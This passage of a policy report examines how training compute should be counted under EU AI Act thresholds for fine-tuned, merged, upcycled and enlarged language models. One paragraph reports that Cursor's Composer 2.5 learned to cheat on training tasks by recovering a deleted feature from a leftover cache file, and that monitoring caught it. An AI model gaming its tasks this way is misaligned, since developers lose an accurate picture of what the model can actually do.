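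DeepSeek did this on a larger scale for DeepSeek-V3.1, training the original V3 base model on another 630 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 and 209 billion at 128,000. It says these are 10 and 3.3 times the amounts it used for V3, which implies about 63 billion tokens for each of the original phases. The tokens used to extend the context therefore rose from under 1% of V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens to almost 6%.

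The formula 6 × parameters × tokens underestimates training compute because it leaves out the comparisons that the attention layers make between each token and the earlier ones. The number of these comparisons grows with the length of the text.

The size of the error is easy to work out for a standard dense model. Suppose the model has L layers and represents each token with d numbers, called its width. It then has about 12Ld² weights, so the forward pass takes about 24Ld² operations per token. Comparing a token with one earlier token, and drawing information from it, takes about 4d operations in each layer. In a text of n tokens, each token has n/2 others before it on average, so attention adds about 2Lnd operations. Dividing this by the cost of using the weights gives

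2Lnd / 24Ld² = n / 12d

The backward pass takes twice as many operations of both kinds, so the ratio stays the same. A better estimate of training compute is therefore

C ≈ 6PD × (1 + n / 12d)

The 100-billion-parameter model in the running example might have 80 layers and a width of 10,240. With those dimensions, the correction is small at the sequence lengths developers use for most pretraining and very large at the lengths they use to extend context.

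| Length of training texts (tokens) | Compute missing from the formula's estimate |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3% |
| 32,768 | 27% |
| 131,072 | 107% |
| 262,144 | 213% |

If the developer gave this model the same long-context training as DeepSeek-V3.1, the formula would give 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for that training. The corrected figure is 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 47% higher and outside the 30% margin the Commission allows. The correction raises the ratio of this compute to the base model's from 6.3% to 9.0%. It changes the finished model's total by only about 6%, because most of the model's training used short texts.

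For DeepSeek's own model the gap is probably wider, because its mixture-of-experts design reduces the compute needed to apply the weights but not the compute needed for attention. But developers can reduce attention compute by packing several short documents into one long sequence and preventing the model from comparing tokens from different documents, or by using designs that skip some of the comparisons.

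The European Commission warns that the formula is only for large dense models, but its definition of "large" seems to contain a mistake. It compares one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, but the calculation above shows that it should use the width instead. For the example model and texts of 131,072 tokens, one twelfth of the length is about 10,900. This is slightly more than the width, so attention doubles the compute, but it is about nine million times smaller than the number of parameters. A provider who followed the Commission's wording would therefore think the formula was safe to use and miss half the compute.

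### Several releases from one set of weights

Developers can release updates in a chain, where each version continues from the last, or in branches, where each starts from the same older checkpoint. Cursor does both. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are branches, both built from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor also updates Composer in a chain of very small steps, training it on users' reactions to it and releasing an improved checkpoint "multiple times a day".

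Chained and branched updates give different totals. Suppose a developer has a base model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and makes three updates of 8 × 10^23 FLOP each. In a chain, where each update starts from the previous release, the totals are 8.8, 9.6 and 10.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the third release passes the EU threshold of 10^25. If each update instead branches from the original base, every release totals 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and none passes the threshold.

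A branch's total should include only the training that its own weights went through. For Kimi K2.5, this excludes any K2 training after the checkpoint that Moonshot started from. The Commission would treat all three branches in the example as one model, but it does not explain how to calculate a single total for a model with several sets of weights. Adding up the branches would give 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more training than any of the releases went through. It makes more sense to calculate a total for each release and use the highest.

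Updates made after release can also take a model over the threshold. The Commission wants a provider whose planned total is below 10^25 to track its compute throughout the model's life and to notify it if the total reaches the threshold, so a company that updates its model every day needs a running total. A provider might dispute this and argue that later training does not count, because a recital of the AI Act refers to computation used "prior to deployment".

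### The EU lifecycle rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its "large pre-training run". Any later work on the model by the provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. This applies however much compute the work uses, because the one-third criterion applies only to independent companies.

Applied literally, the rule makes Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math part of the same model as the Qwen2.5 they came from, although Alibaba gives them separate names and people use them for different things. If an independent company had trained Qwen2.5 on 6.5 trillion tokens of code, it would normally have become a provider and had to write its own documentation, whereas Alibaba would only have to update the documentation for its existing model.

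Cursor counts as an outsider here, even though it had Moonshot's permission. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. But Cursor trained the model for its own product and sells it under its own name, so it was hardly acting on Moonshot's behalf. Once Cursor counts as a provider, its daily changes to Composer are presumably updates to its own model. It is less clear whether Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are one model or two, because the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the large pretraining run, which Moonshot carried out.

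The Commission's main reason for the rule is that it is hard to tell where one model stops and the next begins, because developers work in overlapping steps, compressing models, merging their weights and training them on each other's outputs. The Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to manage risks over each model's whole lifecycle, which would be difficult if every update started a new one.

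Updates are still regulated under the rule. The provider must keep its documentation current and apply its copyright policy to new training. According to *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the provider must also update its public summary of training data when it adds more, every six months or sooner if the change is significant. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, the provider must assess its risks continuously. For a provider that already has all these duties, it makes little practical difference whether the law calls an update a new model.

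Clifford Chance notes that earlier working documents also applied the one-third criterion to the original provider, so a larger change would have produced a distinct model. This stricter rule would have treated Alibaba and an independent company alike. It would also have given providers close to the limit a reason to delay improvements, including safety improvements.

By contrast, under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, a substantial modification creates a new system that needs a new formal assessment, even if the original provider made the change. The exception, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), is a change that the provider planned for in the first assessment. An update could therefore leave a general-purpose model legally the same but turn the hiring software that runs on it into a new system.

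### Models first sold before August 2025

The lifecycle rule makes the biggest difference for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission applies the later compliance date of 2 August 2027 to these models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so a model released in July 2025 can be updated for two years before its provider has to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

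DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V3.1 in late August 2025, a few weeks after the cut-off. If V3 was on the EU market before the cut-off, V3.1 has the later compliance deadline under the lifecycle rule, even though DeepSeek trained it on another 0.84 trillion tokens. A competitor that released a model trained from scratch on the same day as V3.1 had to comply immediately.

The Commission has some reason to be lenient about old training runs. A provider may not have kept records of the data it used years earlier, and the Commission does not require it to retrain an old model, or make the model unlearn data, where that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. The provider is asked to disclose and justify the gaps instead. But these difficulties are a weak reason to exempt new training on old weights, since the provider can record the data it adds from now on. The Commission could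 have kept the later date for the original training and applied the duties to each update from the day of its release, much as it limits an ordinary modifier's duties to the modification.

This problem will end in August 2027, when the duties apply to both old and new models. Until then, a provider with an older model has an incentive to keep updating it instead of training a replacement.

### A second pretraining run on old weights

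Clifford Chance reads the guidelines as allowing one exception for original providers, which is that a new large pretraining run creates a new model. This clearly applies when the run starts from random weights. For example, Cursor and its partner SpaceXAI announced in 2026 that they were training a much larger model from scratch, and whatever they release from that run will be a new model.

Kimi K2.5 is a much harder case because Moonshot did a second pretraining run as large as the first, but started it from the first run's weights. The Commission defines a large pretraining run as the "foundational" run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Specialized fine-tuning and other later improvements may follow it.

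There are good arguments for treating K2.5 as a new model. It was trained on 15 trillion new tokens of general text, images and video, as many tokens as K2. Moonshot trained the whole language model on this mixture, keeping the proportion of images constant, instead of attaching an image reader to a finished model. It also changed the mix of text and added new data. If a run like this does not start a new lifecycle, a company that always reuses its old weights could keep extending one "model" indefinitely.

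The opposing argument is that the Commission includes in the same lifecycle "any subsequent development" after the large pretraining run, and sets no limit on the size of that development. K2.5 comes after K2's pretraining and depends on it. "Foundational" could also mean the first run, which everything else builds on.

Moonshot calls the run "large-scale joint pre-training" in its technical report but "continued pretraining" in the Kimi announcement of the model, so its terms do not resolve the question. If a legal test depended on the label, developers could choose how their runs were classified.

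A workable test is whether the run would count as a large pretraining run if it had started from random weights. K2.5's run clearly would, but DeepSeek-V3.1's would not, because its 0.84 trillion tokens of mainly long documents were meant to extend a finished model. Qwen2.5-Coder's run is harder to classify. Its 5.5 trillion tokens are enough to train a capable model from scratch, but the aim was to specialise the model in code, which the Commission's definition treats as a later step.

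K2.5 is a new model on this test. That seems the better reading of the guidelines, though a court could disagree. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in early 2026. The compute total is the same whether K2.5 is a new model or the same model as K2, but the timing of any EU duties Moonshot has for it may differ. Those duties applied from K2.5's release in the EU if it is new, but may not apply until August 2027 if it is the same model.

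### Version names and repeated safety tests

A model's name is a poor guide to the size of an update. Moonshot raised its version number by 0.5 for an update that doubled the training compute, while DeepSeek raised its own by 0.1 for one that added about 6% more tokens. Alibaba kept the number and added a word for an update of 31%. Some names contain a date, as in NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), a page for a model that appeared on Hugging Face at the end of July 2026. A date helps users identify which weights they have, but it doesn't show how much those weights differ from the previous ones. Cursor releases daily checkpoints of Composer to users without changing the name.

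Some developers have set their own compute thresholds for repeating safety tests. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Both companies have since revised these documents.

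These limits are much higher than the EU's criterion for outsiders, which corresponds to a 1.33-fold increase. By raw compute alone, Kimi K2.5 has about twice the total of K2 and would have reached neither company's limit. Composer 2 has about four times the total of Kimi K2.5, just enough to reach Anthropic's limit, and Composer 2.5 has nearly seven times the total of Kimi K2.5, enough to reach both. The time limits matter more for rolling updates, because a developer that changes its model every day may take years to quadruple its compute but would still have to repeat the tests after three or six months.

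Harmful changes can appear well before a model reaches a compute limit. When Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had used for Composer 2, the model learned new ways to cheat on them. In one task, it was supposed to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, but it found a leftover cache file and worked out the missing part from that. Cursor caught this with monitoring tools during training. A developer that waited for a compute limit before looking for such behaviour could release many versions with the problem.

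The Commission does not set a compute threshold for repeating tests. For systemic-risk models, it suggests combining continuous measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. CERRE similarly proposes periodic checks on whether small updates to high-risk systems have added up to a substantial change. It points out that general-purpose systems lack an initial formal assessment to compare with. Their providers could use their last full set of safety tests as the baseline.

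### Questions for classifying an update

A developer or regulator can classify most updates under the EU rules by asking these questions in order:

1. Who did the training? If it was an independent company, compare its compute with the base's, using the one-third criterion. If it was the original provider or someone acting for it, go to the next question.
2. Would the run count as a large pretraining run if it had started from random weights? If so, treat the result as a new model. If not, it is an update to the existing one.
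3. Which checkpoint did the run start from? Add up the training behind those weights and the new training, and leave out other branches.
4. How long were the training texts? If their length is more than about twice the model's width, attention adds over 15% to the formula's estimate and the developer should include it.
5. Does the total now pass 10^25 FLOP? If so, the provider has to notify the Commission.
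6. When did the model first reach the EU market? An update to a model from before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027. For a new model, the duties apply from release.
7. Do the last safety tests still describe the model? If its abilities or behaviour have changed noticeably, the developer should repeat them, whatever the answers to the other questions.

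## Merged, upcycled and enlarged models

The updates in the last section each started from one base model and kept its size. Some developers instead combine several trained models into one, or use a trained model's weights to build a larger one. In these cases, adding up the parent models' compute totals can count the same training more than once, and the ratio of new to old training tokens no longer equals the ratio of new to old compute.

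### How merging works

A developer can merge models that have the same architecture, usually fine-tunes of the same base model. The simplest method is to average each weight across the models. If a weight is 0.56 in one fine-tune and 0.52 in another, it becomes 0.54 in the merged model.

Another method, task arithmetic, adds up what each fine-tune changed. The developer subtracts the base's weights θ₀ from those of each fine-tune, which gives a "task vector" v, and adds the vectors to the base:

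θ = θ₀ + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

The developer chooses the strength α applied to each fine-tune's changes. If each α is 1/k, the result is the plain average of the k fine-tuned models. If each α is 1, a weight that was 0.50 in the base and that two fine-tunes raised by 0.06 and 0.02 becomes 0.58. Fine-tunes can change the same weight in opposite directions, so two refinements remove some of the changes before merging. TIES drops the small changes and chooses the direction of the rest by majority vote. DARE drops changes at random and scales up those that remain.

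Evolutionary search automates the choice of strengths. A program makes many merges with different settings, tests each on a set of questions, keeps the best and varies them to make the next generation. The Tokyo company Sakana AI published a well-known version in 2024, which can also search over which layers to take from which model. The program has to run every candidate, although it trains none of them. For 1,000 merges of a 100-billion-parameter model, each tested on a million tokens, that takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Developers can normally leave evaluations out of the EU's cumulative count, but these tests arguably belong in it because they determine the final weights. Their compute is only 0.0025% of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP in the running example.

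Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what merging achieves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine subjects such as algebra, chemistry and code, and evaluated 10,866 merges. The average loss followed a simple curve:

L = L∞ + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of fine-tunes in the merge, L∞ is a floor that is lower for larger models, A is the possible gain and b is a small correction. Averaging cancels differences between fine-tunes, so the variance falls in proportion to 1/k. Most of the gain comes from the first five or six fine-tunes. If b is zero, going from one fine-tune to five removes 80% of A, and going from five to ten removes another 10%.

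They also compared merging with fine-tuning a single model on all the subjects together. Merging came close in performance and used negligible chip time, but that excludes the time spent training the fine-tunes that were merged. When their training is included, the two approaches use about the same compute for the same data.

### Counting each run once

Suppose a base model took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten developers each fine-tuned it with 10^22, and someone averages the ten results. The lineage is a graph of training runs:

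```
                   ┌── fine-tune 1   (10^22) ──┐
                   ├── fine-tune 2   (10^22) ──┤
base run (10^24) ──┤        ...                ├── merged model
                   └── fine-tune 10  (10^22) ──┘
```

The graph contains eleven runs. Adding each run once gives 10^24 + 10 × 10^22, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the totals of the ten parents, at 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP each, gives 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The second total exceeds the threshold only because it includes the base run ten times.

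The rule that avoids double counting is to trace every parent back to random weights, list all the training runs along the way, and add each run once. With two parents, that means adding their totals and subtracting the compute they share. If they branched from different checkpoints of one run, they share only the part of that run up to the earlier checkpoint. A run counts in full even if the merged model keeps only some of the weights it produced, because there is no good way to divide compute among weights that were trained together.

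The experiments by Wang, Gu and colleagues support this rule, which Erben and colleagues also recommend. Fine-tuning one model on all ten datasets would take the same 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and a merged model performs nearly as well as one fine-tuned that way. No result suggests that the merged model performs like one with nine times as much training.

A developer often doesn't need the whole graph to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. The true total is at least the largest parent's total and at most the sum of all the parents' totals, so the developer needs more detail only if the threshold falls between those two figures.

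In the annex to its guidelines, the Commission tells developers to include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". It does not explain how to count ancestors that the parent models share. Counting each training run once is the better reading, because the AI Act's measure is the computation used to train the model, and the base run happened only once. A cautious developer could still read the annex as requiring the sum of the parents' totals. The Commission could resolve this ambiguity by adding one sentence. The question doesn't arise for distillation, because the EU excludes the parent model's compute.

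### The Chimera models

The German company TNG Technology Consulting has merged models at close to the largest scale available. *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) describes how its researchers combined two 671-billion-parameter models descended from DeepSeek-V3: the reasoning model R1 and the faster V3-0324. The merged model, R1T Chimera, takes its routed experts (those the router chooses between) from R1 and everything else from V3-0324. Without further training, it scored about as well as R1 on TNG's tests and used about 40% fewer output tokens.

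Even averaging all the weights of two such models takes only about 2 × 10^12 operations, which an A100 chip could in principle do in a hundredth of a second.

The counting rule matters for real models such as the successor, R1T2. It has three parents, R1-0528, R1 and V3-0324, according to TNG Technology Consulting's *Release of DeepSeek-TNG R1T2 Chimera* (2025). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. If post-training was 20% of R1's total, as Erben and colleagues reported, it added about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

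| Method | R1T2's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Adding the three parents' totals | At least 1.07 × 10^25 |
| Counting each run once | 4.1 × 10^24, plus the training behind the two updates |

The first method puts R1T2 in the systemic-risk class. Under the second, R1T2 would fall in that class only if the additional training behind V3-0324 and R1-0528 totaled at least 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost twice the compute used to pretrain V3. That seems unlikely, though this calculation doesn't include DeepSeek's figures for the two updates.

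The model's test results don't support the higher figure either. Its Hugging Face model card, *DeepSeek-TNG-R1T2-Chimera*, lists a score of 82.3 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. That is higher than the scores of two of its parents, R1 (79.8) and V3-0324 (59.4), but well below that of the third, R1-0528 (91.4).

The card also advises users in the EU to check their compliance with the AI Act or stop using the model after 1 August 2025. The compute tests are little reason for them to stop, because the model's total training compute is probably well below 10^25 FLOP, TNG added almost no compute of its own, and the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, not users.

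A merge can also change a model's behaviour while its training compute stays the same. Klagges and colleagues varied the share of R1 in the mixture and found that the merged model usually marked the end of its reasoning, as R1 does, once that share reached 50.4%, but generally did not below that. The merges above and below this threshold have the same ancestors and the same FLOP count.

### The one-third test when there are several originals

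The EU's one-third test compares a modification with the original model, but for a merge it is unclear whether the original is the shared base, the largest parent or all the parents together. The choice makes no difference if only the compute used for the merge itself counts, because merging uses almost no compute compared with any of these. Somebody who only merges models would then never become a provider under the compute criterion.

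This creates a larger gap than a single modification does. Suppose three companies each fine-tune the same base model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP with another 1.8 × 10^24, or 30%. None of them is a provider by the compute criterion, and each of their models totals 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. If a fourth company merges the three models, the result has 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP of distinct training behind it, which is above the threshold, even though no company in the chain has passed one third.

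The Commission could close the gap by treating the parent with the most training compute as the original and every training run outside its ancestry as the modification. In this example, the other two fine-tunes add 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to a parent of 7.8 × 10^24, or 46%, so the fourth company would be a provider. In the merge of ten small fine-tunes, the ratio would be only 9%.

The current guidelines offer little support for this method, because the fourth company did not use the compute that the method would attribute to it. The method would also impose a provider's full duties on someone who ran a script for a few minutes. Requiring them to tell the Commission that the merged model exists would be more proportionate.

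### Upcycling a dense model

In upcycling, a developer turns a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of the dense model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The developer copies the feed-forward part several times to make the experts and copies everything else once. A new router, which starts with random weights, chooses which experts process each token. The experts are identical at first, so the router's choice doesn't affect the output until further training makes them different.

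*Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) gives the arithmetic for a common design with eight experts, two of which are used for each token. The feed-forward part has 12 weights for every 4 in the attention part.

| Model | Weights per layer, in the same units | Compared with the dense model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 + 12 = 16 | 1 |
| Upcycled, all weights | 4 + 8 × 12 = 100 | 6.25 |
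| Upcycled, weights in use for one token | 4 + 2 × 12 = 28 | 1.75 |

The upcycled model is more than six times as large, but each token takes only 1.75 times as much compute. Suppose a company upcycles a 10-billion-parameter model that was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and trains it on 2 trillion more. Each token uses 17.5 billion parameters, so the new training takes 6 × 17.5 billion × 2 trillion, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is 35% of the base model's compute, just above one third, although the company added 20% as many tokens. If it mistakenly counted all 62.5 billion parameters, it would get 125%.

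The cumulative count is 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The eight experts are copies of weights from the same training run, so that run counts once.

The factor of 1.75 depends on the design. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a version that splits each feed-forward part into two halves and then duplicates the halves. The router's starting weights ensure that every token goes to one copy of each half, which again leaves the output unchanged. A token then uses about as many weights as it did in the dense model, so here the ratio of tokens approximates the ratio of compute.

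### When upcycling saves compute

Liew and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters in total and fitted the loss L to two token counts, D₁ for the dense model and D₂ for the upcycled one:

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

A, E and the three α are positive constants. Training the dense model for longer makes the first factor smaller, so the upcycled model starts from a lower loss. But it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so the model improves more slowly from there. The paper suggests that experts copied from a heavily trained model are already so good that they don't easily become different from one another.

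One study estimated that, for a model with eight experts made from a 1-billion-parameter base, upcycling is more efficient than training from scratch only up to a budget of about 4 billion tokens. It also found that a developer who has no dense model yet should train the final architecture directly. Upcycling therefore makes most sense when somebody has already trained the dense model.

The Allen Institute for AI decided against upcycling for its own models based on its earlier experiment with OLMoE, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026). Researchers upcycled a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and was ahead after about 600 billion. The original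 1-billion-parameter model also lacked a normalisation step that makes training more stable, so the upcycled model lacked it too. Tao and colleagues still consider upcycling attractive if a suitable dense model exists and the developer plans only a short training run.

Newer methods may preserve more of the advantage. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) replaces some of the copied weights with random ones so that the experts can specialise. The resulting model, which uses 5.9 billion parameters per token, performed about as well as a 13-billion-parameter dense model and used roughly a quarter of the training FLOP. Some of that saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design rather than from upcycling, because the comparison was with a dense model.

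### Adding layers or units

A developer can also enlarge a model and keep it dense. The 2015 method Net2Net does this without changing the model's output. To widen a layer, the developer copies a hidden unit and halves the outgoing weights of both copies, so together they have the same effect as the original. To add depth, the developer inserts a layer that at first passes its input through unchanged.

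SOLAR-10.7B's developers used a cruder method called depth up-scaling. They took two copies of the 32-layer model Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the two remaining sets of 24 layers. Joining the copies this way disrupts the output, so they trained the 48-layer model further to repair it. Mistral 7B's training run still counts only once, even though half of its layers appear twice in the new model.

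SOLAR has about 1.5 times as many parameters as its base model, so training it on each new token takes about 1.5 times as much compute. Further training of such a model therefore uses one third of the base model's training compute after about 22% as many tokens as the base model was trained on.

LLaMA Pro uses a third method, block expansion. It inserts eight new blocks among the 32 blocks of Llama 2 7B, sets them to have no effect at first, and trains only those. The usual formula, which counts six operations per parameter per token, overstates the compute for this training. A frozen weight needs two operations in the forward pass and two more to carry the error signal back, but not the two that calculate the change to the weight. With a fifth of the blocks in training, the average is about 4.4 operations, so the formula's figure is about a third too high.

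Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments on model expansion and concluded that it saves between 20% and 76% of training compute. The 76% figure is for DeiT-B, an image classifier. For the language models they name, the savings range from 22.5% for GPT-2 Medium to 59.9% for a small GPT model, and all of these models have fewer than 400 million parameters. They also reproduce a comparison in which enlarged models matched ordinary ones using about half the compute, although training the small starting model took only 1% of the total.

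### Whether the total predicts performance

Researchers can use these experiments to compare a reused model's cumulative count with the compute needed to train a model from scratch to the same performance. If the two were always about equal, the cumulative count would be a good guide to capability.

| Experiment | Cumulative count ÷ compute from scratch |
|---|---|
| Model expansion, in the comparison above | About 0.5 |
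| Upcycling, 2022 study | About 0.64 |
| Upcycling, OLMoE | About 3.3 |

The two upcycling figures are rough because they assume that each token takes 1.75 times as much compute after upcycling. The 2022 figure uses Liew and colleagues' illustration, in which 2 trillion dense tokens plus 0.4 trillion upcycled tokens are equivalent to 2.4 trillion tokens from scratch. For OLMoE, the dense training took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the next 500 billion tokens, after upcycling, took about 5 × 10^21. The model trained from scratch needed only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP to match the upcycled model.

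The cumulative count can therefore be half the from-scratch figure or more than three times that figure, depending on the method and how long the developer trains the model afterwards, so no single correction would fit all of these cases.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose lower compute thresholds for developers who use model expansion. They worry that a developer could enlarge a model until it matches the capabilities of one above the threshold, while keeping total training compute below it. They would lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the US, or to 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest compute saving from expansion.

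The concern is reasonable, but the lower threshold works poorly with a cumulative count. At least some of the savings they cite assume that the small model already exists, while the EU's total includes that model's training. Suppose a developer enlarges a model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, then trains the result with 3 × 10^24 more. If expansion halves the new training needed, the result is as good as a model trained from scratch with 6 × 10^24, well below 10^25. But the lower threshold would still cover it, because the cumulative count is 7 × 10^24. Comparing only the new training with the lower threshold would avoid this error.

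The evidence is also too limited to set a legal threshold. The largest reductions in compute come from models thousands of times smaller than those trained with about 10^25 FLOP, and the upcycling results show that an early advantage can disappear in a longer training run. Regulators would do better to require developers to disclose when they have enlarged a model and then test it.

### Barnett's case that recycling has limited benefit

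In Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023), Matthew Barnett asks how much the leading developers could gain by building each new model from the last. Barnett compares real compute, C, which the developer uses for the newest run, with adjusted compute, A, which would be needed to reach the same performance from scratch. Recycling helps if A/C is above 1.

Barnett first considers a new model that learns from an old one's outputs. Each generation's compute is r times the last, and a fraction α of the old adjusted compute carries over:

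Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁

After many generations, A/C settles at r / (r − α). If everything carries over, α is 1 and A is the sum of all the runs. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, Barnett's estimate of the trend at the time, the ratio is 1.3. Including software progress raises growth to 10.5-fold a year and lowers the ratio to 1.1. At these rates, old runs are so much smaller than new ones that reusing them hardly matters. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, the ratio would be about 4.

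Barnett is more pessimistic about reusing weights directly, because the developer also keeps the old architecture and misses some of the later progress in algorithms. Barnett expects direct reuse to become counterproductive after a few generations. OLMoE's missing normalisation step is a small example of the problem.

If the base model supplied a quarter of the total training compute for Cursor's Composer 2, the cumulative count is only 1.33 times the incremental count, which covers just Cursor's own training.

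The expansion experiments fit less well with Barnett's assumption that an operation spent on an old model is worth at most one operation on the new one. In the comparison where the small model took 1% of the compute and the total fell by half, each operation on the small model replaced roughly fifty or more operations on the large one. Barnett also chose values for α without measuring them, and notes that recycling could matter more if better models speed up AI research.

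Barnett's conclusion applies to developers whose own budgets grow quickly, which most people who modify a model don't have. Tülu 405B's total training compute was roughly 80,000 times that of the tuning step the Allen Institute added. For a modifier like this, the compute figure depends almost entirely on whether the count is cumulative or incremental.

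## How much a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model

The Allen Institute's tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used too little compute to count under the EU's one-third test, and it would also have fallen below SB 1047's fixed threshold. Excluding such changes makes sense if a modification that takes little compute also changes the model little. Researchers have tested this and found that the effect of a small modification depends mostly on whether the base model already had the relevant skill in some form.

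### Measuring a change in units of pretraining

A gain of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a number of FLOP. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the two on one scale with the *compute-equivalent gain*:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train a model. C′ is the compute that an unmodified model would need to match the modified model's score. A gain of 5 means that the modification raised the score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

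The base model in the running example took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose a company uses 1% of that compute to modify it and gets a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on some test. The cumulative count is 8.08 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But on that test, the modified model performs like one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and that fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. These are some of their estimates:

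| Modification | Share of the base's compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: answering questions with a web browser | 0.01% | Over 13 on a question-answering test |
| Toolformer: using a calculator, search engine and other tools | 0.1% | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates |
| InstructGPT: following instructions | 0.31% | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests |
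| Learning from a larger model's explanations | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text | 10% | About 5 in science and technology, over 67 in mathematics |

The costs in the table differ by a factor of 1,000, but the gains do not rise with cost. Some techniques need no training. Prompting a model to reason step by step, for example, gave a gain of over 9 on many tests, although each answer took about ten times as much computation.

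Davidson and colleagues took these rough figures from other researchers' papers and say they have little confidence in any single one. Many of the figures are only lower bounds. A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to a particular test. In the last row, the same training was worth 5 times the compute in one field and over 67 times in another. More pretraining usually helps with nearly everything, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark is worth much less than five times the compute.

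*Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives a smaller number, but a firmer one because the Google researchers trained the models themselves. They trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, on another 1.3 billion tokens from its original data, which took 0.16% of the original compute. They changed only the task, training PaLM to fill in missing passages as well as predict the next token. The method, UL2R, generally uses 0.1–1% of the original compute.

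"Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute" compares PaLM's average scores on 26 language tasks with and without extra training called UL2R. A version of PaLM that had used about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, including UL2R, matched the ordinary PaLM at 2.5 × 10^24, which is about 2.3 times as much compute. UL2R improved the fully trained model on 21 of the 26 tasks. In a separate set of harder tasks, the model's score for detecting sarcasm rose from 69.1 to 86.1, but its score for putting events in order fell from 92.3 to 86.5. UL2R used no new data, so it probably helped PaLM make better use of what it had already learned.

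By the formula, the extra training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. If the base was an ordinary model, that would have been enough to make an independent modifier a provider under the AI Office's April 2025 draft. Under the final one-third test, the modifier could use 200 times as much compute before becoming a provider.

### Reasoning from a thousand examples

Newer experiments have produced large gains with far less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, each paired with step-by-step reasoning written by a Google Gemini model. The run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model went from solving 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (26.7%) to solving 15 (50.0%), and its score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

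Fine-tuning for 26 minutes on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation uses about 10^19 FLOP. The formula gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model, so fine-tuning added 0.0003% to the training compute. The team would have needed more than 100,000 such runs to reach one third of the base model's compute.

Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions, which takes more compute, gave no substantial improvement over training on the chosen 1,000. Choosing 1,000 questions at random, or by a single criterion such as length, lowered the AIME score by about 30% on average. Having the finished model generate more reasoning before answering raised the score further, to 56.7%, without more training.

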